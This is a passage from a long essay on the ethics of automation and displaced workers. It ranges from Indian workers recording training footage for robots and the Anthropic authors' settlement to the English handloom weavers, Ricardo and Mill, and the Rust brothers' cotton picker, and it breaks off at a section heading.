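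Poverty can't cancel consent altogether, or a poor person could never validly accept any job. Protecting Sriramyachandra from the recording work on those grounds would also cost her the best hourly rate she has found. Poverty is a better reason for insisting on fair terms, such as a written contract and a rate that can't fall by a third in a week. Someone who agreed to 300 rupees an hour has not agreed to 200, even if she can't afford to quit.

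Better contracts wouldn't solve another problem with consent. A tailor who wears a camera for two weeks might record 60 hours. If developers need 100 million hours, that is less than a millionth of the total. If she refused, she would lose 15,000 rupees at Sriramyachandra's rate and would not delay the robot. It makes sense for her to accept even if she would vote to stop the whole project. So although her acceptance is good evidence that she agreed to the recording, it is hardly any evidence that she agreed to lose her trade.

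She can't agree on behalf of other tailors either, and the robot will compete with all of them. Ponni, a 55-year-old who makes flower garlands by a Bengaluru roadside, wore a phone on her forehead for pay and told AFP's reporters that the problem would fall on the next generation. Astha Kapoor, who runs a research institute in the same city, argues that workers need rights over such data as a group, because the harm affects them as a group. Kapoor thinks India's data protection law doesn't fit the case well, because it covers personal data and it hardly matters whose hands are in the video.

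A group right to veto recording could also go wrong. Established tailors might use it to protect their own incomes at the expense of a neighbour who needs the 250 rupees, and the data companies might move to another town. A group right to bargain over the terms seems easier to defend. It could cover pay, deletion and what happens if the robots work, and each person would still be free to refuse.

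### Writers, and what $1.5 billion paid for

Writers also helped to train machines without being asked, and some have received money. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic over its use of pirated books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on their books was "fair use", which under American copyright law requires neither permission nor payment. But he found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic settled later that year for $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

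The money goes to the owners of 482,460 listed works, who have claimed 440,490 of them, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. A first instalment of $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the total, was due in the week of 23 November 2026, so the full payment should be about $3,150. By default, the author and publisher of an ordinary trade book split that equally. Strauss (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Settlement Update* that the publisher Bloomsbury stands to receive about $21 million for 14,087 titles. Authors whose books weren't registered in time with the US Copyright Office get nothing from the settlement, though they can still sue.

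Legally, the settlement compensates writers for piracy, not for helping to build an AI or for work they lose to it. The court had allowed them to sue as a group only over piracy, and the settlement leaves them free to bring claims over what Claude writes. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the two pirated collections were not in the training data of any model it released commercially. The Associated Press account in ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) instead says that Anthropic used pirated copies to train the chatbot. If Anthropic is right, a writer may receive $1,500 for a file that was not used to train Claude, while another whose book Anthropic bought and trained on receives nothing.

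The settlement is therefore poor evidence that the law entitles people to payment for what they teach machines. The writers had legal protections that the tailors lack. They held copyrights, could prove it from a public register, and could claim at least $750 in damages for each work copied unlawfully. At trial, Anthropic might have owed hundreds of billions of dollars. A tailor has no copyright in the way she turns a collar, and most of the consent rules in India's data protection law won't take effect until 2027.

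Many knowledge workers also lack the writers' protection. The insurer owns the billing software its programmer wrote, just as Pearl Apparel owns the shirts its tailors sew. If the insurer let an AI company train on that code in return for a discount, the programmer would get nothing and might never find out. He would be in much the same position as a worker whose factory received a free efficiency report.

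Published code is different because many programmers chose licences that let anyone reuse their work, often on condition that they credited the author. In 2021 OpenAI trained Codex, an early coding model, on public code from the website GitHub, including code under these licences. Some of the programmers later sued, arguing that AI companies had ignored the condition. Programmers had shared their code mostly with other programmers in mind, and many had done so years before anyone could have told them that it would train a machine to write programs.

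Other knowledge workers knowingly train their replacements for pay, like the stallholders in Bengaluru. In *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, the Reuters Institute interviewed four freelance journalists in Canada, India, Germany and the United States who had taken such work while AI was making it harder to earn a living from journalism.

### Do programmers share responsibility for AI?

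The programming profession might seem to bear some responsibility that cleaners don't, even though most programmers never worked on a language model.

Programmers did help AI develop, even when they didn't design it. They wrote the free software that AI laboratories use, and they were among the first to pay for coding assistants, which helped to fund better ones. But programmers who wrote a free spreadsheet tool didn't choose what others would build with it. And if paying for AI makes someone responsible, then the many cleaners and drivers who have paid for a chatbot to write birthday messages are responsible too.

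A more serious charge is that programmers have been automating other people's work for decades. The insurer's billing software probably replaced a roomful of clerks. The programmer earned a salary maintaining it and, as far as we know, never asked what happened to them. If he now says it is always wrong to replace a person with software, the clerks could fairly call him a hypocrite.

He can't consistently condemn the insurer for doing to him what he helped it do to the clerks, but this has much less bearing on whether he should get help. He can still say that people who lose their work to a machine should be helped, as long as he agrees that the clerks should have been too. Many manual workers are in a similar position. A driver who delivers for an online retailer has helped to close shops and put their staff out of work, but few people would refuse him unemployment benefit for that reason.

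Workers' power is a better guide than their profession to how much reason they have to complain about being replaced. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, the company decided not to renew it. People inside a leading laboratory can sometimes change what it builds, and many of them own shares that rise in value if it succeeds, so they have less reason to complain if their own model replaces them. The insurer's programmer has neither the power nor the shares. On Wong's account, he does share a responsibility to repair an unjust process, but so does the cleaner, and this means supporting reform, not giving up their own claims.

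### Whether innocence and contribution can both count

Kirubakaran seems to have two contradictory claims, one to protection because she had no part in building the robots, and one to payment because her hands are in the training data.

The worker can claim both protection and payment for her data. Only choosing to join the project would weaken her claim to protection, and she supplied the data without knowing what it was for. If a man's neighbour secretly borrows his ladder to build a wall that blocks his light, the man can object to the wall and also ask for rent on the ladder, because owning the ladder doesn't mean he took part in building the wall.

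A worker can also have one claim without the other. If a packer works at a factory with no cameras and loses her job to a robot trained on Kirubakaran's work, she has only the claim to protection.

Paying workers for the footage doesn't settle their claim to compensation for lost jobs. Suppose robots trained on 100 million hours of footage earn their makers $10 billion, and a tenth of it goes to the people in the recordings. That is $10 an hour, or $600 for the tailor who recorded 60 hours, which is about three months' pay at the wage Pearl Global agreed to in April. It would be a generous price for the footage, but if the robots then put her out of work for two years, it would replace only about three months of her lost wages.

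The claim to payment is easier to defend against people who think competition wrongs nobody. Thomson's lacemaker had no claim against the inventor of the lace machine. But suppose he had told her he was making a film about village crafts, recorded her hands for a month and built the machine from the film. She could complain about how he got the design, even if she had no right to her customers.

He could reply that he might have learned as much by watching her at the market, as apprentices and rivals have always done for free. Alsup reasoned similarly about books, comparing the training of a language model to teaching schoolchildren to write. The objection is fair where the learning is open and people can avoid it. It is weaker where an employer orders a worker to wear the camera and misleads her about why, and weaker still if the factory is selling the footage, because it then can't easily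 claim that the recordings were free to take.

Innocence can remove an objection to a worker's claim to protection, but it can't create the claim, so it does less than its defenders hope. Ann had no part in setting up the pear company, and on Thomson's view she still has no complaint against it. The claim needs some other basis, such as destitution or the lack of real consent to the risks of the market. Once there is such a basis, nobody can answer "You brought this on yourself" to a worker who had no part in the project. This helps the insurer's programmer as much as the cleaner.

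The two claims do conflict for someone who knowingly trains her replacement for good pay. If a freelance journalist earns well by training a model to write news stories and later loses her reporting work to it, colleagues who refused such jobs might feel that she has less to complain about than they do. They would have a point if she had plenty of other work when she took the job. But if she had already lost most of her commissions to AI, training the model may have been the best job left to her, and refusing it would not have saved anybody's work. In that case, her pay settles what the AI company owes her for the training, but she may still be owed something for the loss of her career.

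The people who train the robots and the people who lose their jobs to them may not live in the same country. Ravi Shankar, who runs Objectways, told NPR that he expects robots to cost more than human labour in India. A robot that costs $5 an hour to run can't compete with Kirubakaran at 40 cents, but it could easily undercut an American packer at $17. If that happens, the worker in Karur will have a claim to payment for training the robot, while the packer in Ohio will have a claim to protection that a fair contract in Karur won't meet.

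## Hand spinners, handloom weavers and the first debate over machinery

Long before anyone filmed Indian workers to train robots, English textile machines put many weavers in India out of work, along with many spinners and weavers in England. The English workers rioted and petitioned Parliament, and the economists David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill argued over whether machinery harmed people like them. Much of today's argument about displacement goes back to that debate.

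### From the spinning wheel to the power loom

In the mid-18th century, British people mostly spun cotton into yarn and wove the yarn into cloth at home, and most of the spinners were women. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took over 50,000 hours, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). That is 16 years of work for one person at 60 hours a week. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut the time to 2,000 hours in 1780, and by about 1795 power-assisted mules had cut it to 300 hours, or five weeks.

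Some spinners gained from the early machines. The spinning jenny was small enough for a cottage, and in 1780 spinners told a parliamentary committee that the poor owned the jennies while the rich generally owned the bigger patent machines. Spinners had less to fear from a machine they could own, but spinning later moved into factories.

Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 and then largely stopped. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought the riots died down because the growing cotton trade soon provided other work for anyone displaced. Many former spinners took up weaving. The Hammonds are probably right about Lancashire, but a widow who spun for a living in a county without cotton weaving had no such work to turn to. Britain took no census until 1801, so we know much less about how the hand spinners fared than about the weavers.

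All the cheap yarn needed weaving, so weavers prospered from about 1780 to 1800. By some accounts they made 40 shillings for a four-day week, though one weaver told Parliament he earned 26 or 27 shillings in 1797. (A pound was 20 shillings, and a shilling was 12 pence, written *d*.) The table shows what happened next, with figures from Acemoglu and Johnson.

| Year | Handloom weavers | A weaver's average weekly pay | Workers in cotton factories |
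|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20s | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8s 3d | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 6s 3d (1830) | 187,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | 331,000 |

In 1806 a weaver earned twice as much as a factory worker, who made about 10 shillings. By 1820 the factory worker's pay had barely changed, and the weaver earned less. Adjusted for prices, weavers' earnings were then about a quarter of what they had been in their best years.

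The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson mostly blame, can't have caused all of the fall in weavers' pay. The rate for weaving muslin at Bolton began to fall soon after 1800, when people still wove nearly all cotton cloth by hand. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn and a loom was cheap, so newcomers kept entering the trade and pushed pay down further. Power looms probably caused more of the fall after 1820. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two of them could weave up to 15 times as much as a weaver at home, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms.

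Employers paid handloom weavers by the piece, and the weavers were not dismissed but saw the rate fall until they could hardly live on it. App drivers lose income in a similar way when their waits between rides grow longer, and like the weavers they have fixed costs. A family of weavers near Colne, in Lancashire, could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and spent 5s 3d of it on loom repairs, rent and other costs. In 1829 it earned 10s 6d, but those costs were still 4s 3d. Its earnings had fallen by 80%, and what it had left for food and clothing had fallen by 87%.

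Some weavers stayed at the handloom because they valued their independence and hated factory discipline, but most had little choice. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and they preferred women and children, who cost less than experienced men.

Whether machines have helped or harmed a worker can therefore depend on the date. A woman who spun by hand as a girl might have lost that work to machines in the 1780s and taken up weaving. By 1795 machines would have given her a better living than the one she lost, but by 1825 they would have been taking that away too. Someone who argued in 1795 that weavers gained nothing from machinery would have been wrong, but the argument would have been much more convincing 30 years later. The weavers were also not badly off at first. The insurer's programmer may be in a similar position today, since cheap computers made his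 skill valuable, as cheap yarn did the weavers', before software began to take over his work.

The argument that weavers should have saved their share from the good years may hold for some of them, but not for those who joined the trade later. There were 164,000 weavers in 1801 and 240,000 in 1820, so at least 76,000, nearly a third of the 1820 total, joined after the good years had ended.

### What the Luddites wanted

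The best-known protesters were the Luddites, who broke textile machinery between 1811 and 1816 and signed threatening letters with the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Many of them operated machines for a living, and they were selective about which machines they broke. In the Midlands they wrecked wide knitting frames that employers used to make cheap, inferior goods, and demanded a return to the trade's established practices. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked the shearing frames and gig mills that were replacing them. In the north-west, where power looms threatened weavers' pay, Luddites also wrote letters asking for higher minimum wages and an end to child labour.

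They had few lawful ways to press these demands. The Combination Acts made it a crime for workers to join together to raise wages, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. Acemoglu and Johnson note that factory owners agreed not to hire workers who had left another local employer, but the government never enforced the Acts against them. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot".

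The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. At York in January 1813 prosecutors charged more than 60 men, many of whom had nothing to do with the movement. The court acquitted 30, hanged 17 and sent others to penal colonies overseas. Three of the hanged men had murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. Nothing excuses the murder, but it has little bearing on whether the cloth finishers had a fair complaint. Workers were also not free to strike, which makes the frame-breaking harder to condemn.

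Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824. An editor's note to *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, by the Select Committee on the Combination Laws, gives much of the credit to Joseph Hume, an MP who believed in free markets and thought they should include unions. Repeal did little for the handloom weavers, because they worked in scattered cottages and any newcomer with a loom could undercut them. Cleaners who work alone for many small employers have much the same difficulty today.

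### Why Ricardo changed his mind

Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery didn't reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he changed his mind. In a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he wrote that replacing people with machines was "often very injurious" to workers.

He had assumed that an employer who needed fewer workers in one trade would use the money saved to hire them in another. If machines quadrupled the output of stockings and people wanted only twice as many, some stocking-makers would have to make something else, but there would be as much work as before. The new chapter gives an example in which this doesn't happen:

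1. An employer has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay a year's wages. His workers make goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 to live on.
2. The next year, half the workers build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half make goods worth £7,500. He is as rich as before, but much of his wealth is now a machine.
3. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the goods. That leaves £5,500 for the following year's wages, so he can pay fewer than half as many people.
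4. With the machine's help, these workers make goods worth £7,500. This replaces the £5,500 and gives him his £2,000 again.

Ricardo argued that a machine can reduce the total available to pay workers without reducing their employer's profit, which is what the employer cares about. The employer also gains if machinery makes the things he buys cheaper.

Ricardo didn't want to discourage machinery. He admitted that his example makes the machine appear suddenly, while in practice employers buy machines gradually and mostly out of new savings. Cheaper goods would also let employers save more, and in time they might hire as many people as before. If one country held machinery back, its capital would move abroad and employ nobody at home. Other economists thought he had conceded too much. In 1830, McCulloch argued in *Political Economy* that machines usually increase the demand for labour.

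The example assumes that next year's wages have to come out of goods already in store, which few economists would now accept. A firm today can borrow to buy robots and keep paying its other staff. But the distinction between profits and the total paid to workers doesn't depend on that assumption. The owner of the office block who replaced ten cleaners with robots was much better off, while the cleaners together lost $80,000 a year.

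Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress changed Ricardo's mind. He joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief in 1819, when the weavers' protests were at a peak, and would have heard much about them. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Ricardo's main example concerns a farmer who also makes basic goods. The writer John Barton had also sent him a similar argument in 1817, which Ricardo rejected at the time.

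### What Parliament told the weavers

By the 1830s the weavers were asking for a legal minimum wage, and some employers agreed because less scrupulous rivals were cutting pay to undersell them. In March 1834 the Commons discussed a petition about the weavers' distress that recommended setting up local boards of trade, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. A select committee took evidence that year and the next, and recommended a law.

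In 1835 John Maxwell, a Scottish MP, asked the Commons for permission to introduce a bill on handloom weavers. Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers* reports his account of a weaver whose weekly pay had fallen from 26 or 27 shillings in 1797 to 5s 6d, although he now worked two hours longer a day. The Commons refused permission by 129 votes to 41.

Hardly anyone who spoke against setting the weavers' wages by law denied that they were suffering. The minister for trade, Charles Poulett Thomson, argued that if Parliament set wages in one trade, it would have to set them in every trade, and then set prices too. He said a worker should be free to make his own bargain. John Bowring thought the law would fail because a starving weaver who could find work only at 9 shillings would take it, even if the legal rate was 10. He also expected higher pay for hand weaving to give "a new premium to the power-loom".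 Hume pointed out that a law could make employers pay a shilling more but couldn't make customers pay more for the cloth.

The prediction about power looms was probably right, for the same reason that a pay floor for drivers makes robotaxis more attractive. But it is an argument against a minimum wage, not against helping the weavers in some other way. Another MP, William Gillon, challenged Thomson to propose a grant of £20 million, the sum Parliament had recently voted to pay slave owners when it abolished slavery in most of the British Empire. One speaker said that 800,000 people lived by weaving, so the grant would have given them £25 each, or about 21 months' pay at 5s 6d a week.

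Gillon may have meant this mainly as a taunt, and nobody took it up, but it is still hard to answer. Parliament offered the weavers nothing for losing a trade they had practised honestly, although it had compensated slave owners for losing something they should never have owned. It was also willing to interfere with prices. As one of Maxwell's reluctant supporters observed, the Corn Laws already kept up the price of grain, which suited landowners and made the weavers' bread more expensive. Bowring and Hume wanted to repeal those laws too, and Parliament did so in 1846, by which time only about 50,000 handloom weavers were left.

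John Fielden, an MP who was himself a cotton manufacturer, tried again in December 1837, asking the House either to raise the weavers' wages or to cut the taxes on what they bought. His figures for 876 weaving families in Manchester showed that, after rent, fuel, soap and candles, each person had a penny-halfpenny a day for food and clothes. Hansard records that Fielden lost by 73 votes to 11. Thomson now denied that machinery was to blame and said the weavers were simply "too numerous". This was partly true, but it did not help a man of 50 who knew no other trade. Another MP complained that weavers were applying to the factories in vain while government officials arranged contracts there for farm labourers.

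### Mill on those who pay for other people's progress

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill agreed with Ricardo that machinery could harm workers as a whole. He thought this would rarely happen, because employers introduce machines slowly and pay for them out of growing wealth, and he expected workers to benefit in the long run. But he argued that governments still had to relieve the harm to people alive at the time and, if possible, prevent it. If machinery ever spread fast enough to cut seriously into the funds that employed people, he thought legislators should slow it down.

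Mill observed that improvements almost always put some group out of work, even when total employment does not fall. He thought nothing deserved legislators' attention more than the interests of people "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity".

This is consistent with Mill's view in *On Liberty* that disappointed competitors have no right to be spared their loss, as long as the claim is against the government rather than the competitor. A weaver couldn't demand that a mill owner shut down his power looms, but he could ask Parliament for help because the country was gaining at his expense. Mill doesn't say what form the help should take, and a legislator could accept Mill's argument and still vote against Maxwell's bill.

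Mill's reason also differs from the view that only loss and need matter. Flood victims need help, but nobody else got richer from the flood, whereas the weavers' losses were part of a change that made cloth cheaper for everyone. The argument doesn't depend on the work being manual. Mill's examples of displaced workers include copyists, the knowledge workers of their day, who lost their living to the printing press.

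### Engels' pause

The weavers' decline is harder to accept if other workers weren't getting richer either, and the economic historian Robert Allen argues that for a long time they weren't. He calls the period from about 1790 to 1840 "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. By the estimates behind the idea, output per person grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) grew by only 12%. Real wages then caught up, rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%.

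Both sides of the argument about automation can use these figures. The gains did eventually spread, as defenders of machinery say, but the pause lasted 50 years, long enough to take up a weaver's whole working life.

Some historians doubt that the pause happened. They largely agree about workers' money wages but disagree about prices, especially for food. Between 1815 and 1851 real wages rose by 25% on Allen's figures and by 51% on those of Gregory Clark, another economic historian. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf found that the pause largely disappears once they allow for changes in how many days people worked each year. If so, yearly incomes kept up better than daily wages because people worked more days, which is a lesser gain than earning more per day. Even if the pause happened, machines don't explain all of it, because war, population growth and the Corn Laws also held down living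 standards.

Acemoglu and Johnson calculated handloom weavers' real wages using both Allen's prices and Clark's, and found that they collapsed either way.

### What Acemoglu and Johnson conclude about AI

Acemoglu and Johnson think the history shows that workers share in the gains from a new technology, including AI, only if the technology makes additional workers worth hiring and workers have enough power to claim a share.

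The first condition is easy to miss because output per worker can rise sharply while demand for workers falls. Suppose a mill installs machines that let two people do the work of twenty. Each worker now produces ten times as much, but an employer decides whether to hire based on what one more person would add, which in this mill may be almost nothing. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, wages in Britain grew more reliably after about 1850 because railways and heavy industry created new tasks, such as design, maintenance and clerical work. These tasks gave employers reasons to hire people as well as to replace them.

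Acemoglu and Johnson draw on the historian E. P. Thompson, who wrote that weavers lost control over their days as well as their pay. At home a family could stop to eat when it liked and talk or sing at the loom, but the factory set the hours and the pace. Acemoglu and Johnson fear that AI will help employers watch and direct workers minute by minute, which would also weaken workers' bargaining position. The reports on idle time that Egolab offered Indian factories are a small example of such monitoring. Acemoglu and Johnson believe that AI could instead give people better information for solving problems and making decisions, and that the outcome is a choice. They warn that if it is used mainly to automate work and monitor workers, the results could be as bad as in the early 19th century, or worse.

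The history supports the first condition better than the second. Real wages were rising steadily by the late 1830s, but large numbers of urban working men didn't get the vote until 1867, so the vote can't have started the rise. The vote and stronger unions may have helped to keep wages rising. New tasks, votes and unions all spread in the later 19th century, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

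### How far the weavers' case carries over

A displaced worker in Britain or the United States today is much less likely to go hungry than a weaver in 1835. The weavers had only parish relief, and after 1834 asking for it could mean entering a workhouse. Unemployment benefits and public pensions now cover many people, and those who lose work can vote and join a union. Drivers in Massachusetts used their influence as voters and union members to delay robotaxis. People without these protections are closest to the weavers' position. American app drivers, for example, have no unemployment insurance and, like the weavers, pay for their own equipment.

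It also matters whether displaced workers have another trade to go to. Many hand spinners recovered by taking up weaving, which machines couldn't yet do, but the weavers had no similar trade to move into. For now, a cleaner who loses her job to a floor scrubber is more like the spinners, since robots compete with people on cost in very few tasks. If robots became good at most physical work while language models took over office work, she would be more like the weavers.

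Votes and welfare benefits in one country don't protect workers in another. Bowring told the Commons about the handloom weavers of Dacca, now the capital of Bangladesh. The East India Company had once bought 6 to 8 million pieces of Indian cotton cloth a year, but by 1835 it bought almost none. Many of the weavers starved. Bowring blamed cheap English cloth alone, though Britain had also restricted imports of Indian cloth for much of the 18th century. The weavers could not vote for the Parliament whose trade laws affected them, and a British welfare state would not have covered them.

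## The Rust cotton picker: inventors who tried to protect the people it would replace

Like the weavers of Dacca, most Black cotton pickers in the American South of the 1930s could not vote, although they lived under their own country's government. John and Mack Rust, the brothers who invented a machine that could do the pickers' work, were among the few people who tried to protect them from its effects.

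### A year's work on another man's land

A sharecropper grew cotton on a landowner's land for a share of the crop, usually half. He had no income until the harvest, so he bought cornmeal, meat and molasses on credit from the landowner's store, and the landowner took the debt out of his share. If a family's half came to $250 and it owed the store $270, it ended the year $20 in debt. Few sharecroppers in the Mississippi Delta, the cotton country along the river, had received any cash from their crop since 1920, according to Mississippi History Now's *Cooperative Farming in Mississippi*.

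The landowner also kept the accounts. American Heritage published the memories of a Black sharecropper who brought in a good crop and asked to settle up, but was told the books weren't ready. He had little hope of winning in court, where the judge and jury would be white. Poll taxes and literacy tests kept nearly all Black southerners from voting, and Mississippi gave Black children four and a half months of school a year while white children got eight. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) discusses the historian Gavin Wright's argument that southern politicians withheld schooling to stop cheap workers from leaving. When Congress created unemployment insurance and old-age pensions in 1935, it left farm workers out.

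These families had nearly all the grounds for complaint that the airport cleaner's defenders claim for her. They were desperately poor, with no savings, no say and no part in building the picker. But much of this came from laws and customs aimed at Black people, rather than from the kind of work they did. A Black schoolteacher in Mississippi couldn't vote either, and the many white sharecroppers were often just as poor but had better schools.

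Sharecroppers were losing their places before anyone sold a picker. Starting in 1933, the federal government paid landowners to plant less cotton to raise its price. Landowners then needed fewer families and began evicting them that winter, as Yelnosky (2023) recounts in *Views from the Co-op*. They also spent some of the government's money on tractors.

### A wet nail

John Rust grew up in Texas and picked cotton as a boy. Other inventors had tried to pick cotton with rotating spindles, but the cotton stuck to barbed spindles and slipped off smooth ones. One night in 1927, Rust remembered how cotton had stuck to his fingers in the morning dew. He licked a nail, twirled it in some cotton and found that it worked, according to Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton*. His brother Mack, a trained engineer, joined him. Their early backers included a cooperative colony in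 Louisiana, and the brothers leaned towards socialism.

The Rust brothers gave their first big public demonstration at Stoneville, Mississippi, in August 1936. According to Time's *Science* pages, the machine picked 400 pounds in an hour, about four days' work for one person, and cost $1 an hour to run. Pickers earned about a dollar a day, so the machine did $4 worth of picking for $1. But it left some cotton behind and picked up leaves and stems, which lowered the value of a bale by an estimated $3 to $7.

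John Rust told Time that selling the machine in the usual way would cause 75% of workers in sharecropping country to lose their jobs. "We are not willing that this should happen," he said. Others wanted to get rid of the machine. A newspaper in Jackson, Mississippi, proposed sinking it and its plans in the river, and the political boss of Memphis wanted Tennessee to ban it. A ban would have spared families from being evicted because of the machine, but it would also have kept their children in the fields, picking cotton for landowners who liked cheap labour.

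### Four safeguards

The brothers planned to lease the picker only to growers who agreed to pay a minimum wage, limit working hours and employ no children. Leasing, unlike selling, would let them take a machine back from a grower who broke these terms. They made an exception for the Soviet Union, which bought two pickers.

These terms would have protected the people who still worked on a farm after the picker arrived, but not the families it replaced. A minimum wage might even have caused more families to lose their places, by making hand labour more expensive. The terms were never properly tried because growers refused them. In the Depression, growers wanted every advantage they could get, and they could easily find people to pick for a dollar a day.

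The picker also didn't work well enough to make growers accept the brothers' terms. The company had promised 500 machines for the 1937 season, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *John Daniel Rust (1892–1954)*, but it had the money to build only a few. That December, Science News' *Rust Brothers Change Original Plan to Lease Cotton-Pickers* (1937) reported that the brothers had changed their plan to lease the pickers. They also built machines to pick growers' crops under contract, which could have given them even more control than leasing. But the Delta had an unusually wet year, and the machines sank into the mud.

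The brothers' second safeguard was a foundation that would spend most of their proceeds on education and other help for southern workers. It had almost nothing to spend because the company never made the profits meant to fund it. Even a successful company would have struggled to compensate the workers the brothers feared displacing. In September 1936 the agriculture secretary, Henry Wallace, repeated a warning, reported in Time, that an efficient picker might displace more than half a million tenant families. The average southern tenant farmer earned about $212 that year. Replacing one year's income for 500,000 families would have cost $106 million, about 20 times what the farm machinery company International Harvester spent over two decades developing its own picker.

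The brothers also promised to cap their incomes at ten times that of their lowest-paid employee. If that employee earned $600 a year, each brother could keep $6,000, and the rest would be available for the foundation. The cap gave the brothers a reason to raise the lowest wage in their company, but sharecroppers weren't on its payroll. It could have helped sharecroppers only through the foundation, and only if the company made large profits.

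The remaining safeguard concerned land ownership. In spring 1936 the brothers became trustees of Delta Cooperative Farm, about 2,100 acres near Hillhouse, Mississippi. According to a note in Time's *Letters, Apr. 6, 1936* (1936), 20 families would plant cotton there, harvest it with the Rust picker and sell it together. If a picker halves the work, families who own the farm can all stay and work less, whereas a planter can evict half the families on his land.

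The farm opened with 31 families, 19 of them Black. Many had come from an Arkansas plantation whose owner had evicted nearly 100 families. In the first year they averaged about $450 in cash and credit, more than twice what other tenant farmers earned. They had a doctor, a nurse and an elected council. But as Mississippi History Now reports, the farm never made a profit, and donations covered the families' pay. Its papers, held by UNC Libraries, include plans to fund cooperatives from sales of the picker, but very few pickers sold.

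The founders believed that only large collective farms could survive mechanisation, but the members, Yelnosky argues, wanted land of their own to farm as they liked. The resident director could overrule the council, and managers attributed the members' objections to stupidity or immaturity. The members had far more say than they did as sharecroppers, but not over whether they could have their own land, which they cared about most. The trustees sold the farm in 1942.

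### Who made the pickers in the end

In 1940 the Rusts had to sell their workshop equipment. Soon afterwards they couldn't pay a state tax, and their company lost its charter. Mack took several machines west, while John tried two more on a friend's plantation and concluded that they broke down too often to sell.

International Harvester announced a working picker in 1942, but wartime steel shortages delayed production, and it began making the machines commercially in 1948. Other manufacturers followed, including two that used John Rust's patents. Growers could now get a picker without accepting conditions like the brothers'. Rust became wealthy, repaid his backers and set up college scholarships in Arkansas and Mississippi, the closest he came to his earlier plans for the foundation.

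The safeguards failed because the machine was unreliable, the brothers lacked money and cheap labour was plentiful. Competition didn't cause the failure, since the brothers changed the leasing plan more than ten years before International Harvester's pickers went into commercial production.

Competition would probably have defeated the leasing terms later, even if the Rusts' machine had worked well, because a developer can impose conditions on a whole industry only if its customers have no alternative. The Rusts' design used a smooth, wet spindle, but International Harvester succeeded with a barbed one, so the brothers couldn't use their patents to keep it out. They had no control over other kinds of machine either. While their picker was still struggling, Time's *Business* pages reported that a machine that thinned young cotton plants was selling as fast as its maker could build it.

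### Did the picker push people out?

Machines picked 10% of American cotton by 1951 and 90% about 16 years later. Over roughly the same period, millions of Black southerners moved to northern and western cities in the later part of the Great Migration. Historians disagree about whether the picker pushed people off the land or replaced people who were already leaving.

Many workers had left before the mechanical picker arrived. The South's rural Black population fell by 21% between 1940 and 1950, according to Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting*, and growers could buy few of the machines until 1948. War industries were hiring, and people had good reasons to escape segregation. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, argues that the picker allowed cotton growing to continue after the workers had gone. Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attribute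 79% of the decline in hand picking to higher wages elsewhere and 21% to cheaper machines.

Pickers' pay provides a test of whether they were leaving for better jobs or being replaced by machines. Growers would have had to pay more to keep pickers who had better options, but could have paid less if machines reduced the number of people they needed. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, report that the rate for picking fell by 31% between 1949 and 1964, after adjusting for prices. *Invention & Technology* cites pickers' steady wages in the 1950s as evidence against a surplus of workers. But consumer prices rose by about 30% between 1949 and 1964, so an unchanged dollar wage would have bought nearly a quarter less.

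Falling pay shows that demand for pickers shrank faster than the supply, but not that machines were the only reason. Peterson and Kislev compared only two causes, machines and outside wages, so their shares had to add up to 100%. Grove and Heinicke added cotton prices and government programmes, including one that paid growers to plant grass instead of cotton. In most of their estimates, cheaper machines explain about half or more of the decline in hand picking, and outside wages explain at most 26%. In one version of their model, machines explain only 10%, but that version assumes that a bigger crop doesn't make growers want more pickers, which is hard to believe.

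The two sides are also partly explaining different things, job loss and migration. A worker could lose her picking job and stay in Mississippi, or leave for Chicago without ever having seen a machine. In earlier research, Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of the migration of the 1950s to the mechanical picker. Wright gives the most likely account, that better jobs drew people away in the 1940s and falling demand for their work pushed them out in the 1950s. Mae Bertha Carter, who lived on a cotton farm when the machines came, remembered their arrival as "the time we was told to leave the farm."

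Many of those who left did well. Black southerners who moved north had higher employment and earnings than Black people born in the North, according to research summarised by the sociologist William Julius Wilson. People who stayed often did worse, and the old cotton belt still has some of the poorest rural areas in the country. In February 1967 the federal minimum wage began to cover farm workers, which more than doubled pickers' pay to $1 an hour. Growers then stopped hiring most of the few pickers who remained.

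### What the Rusts could and couldn't do

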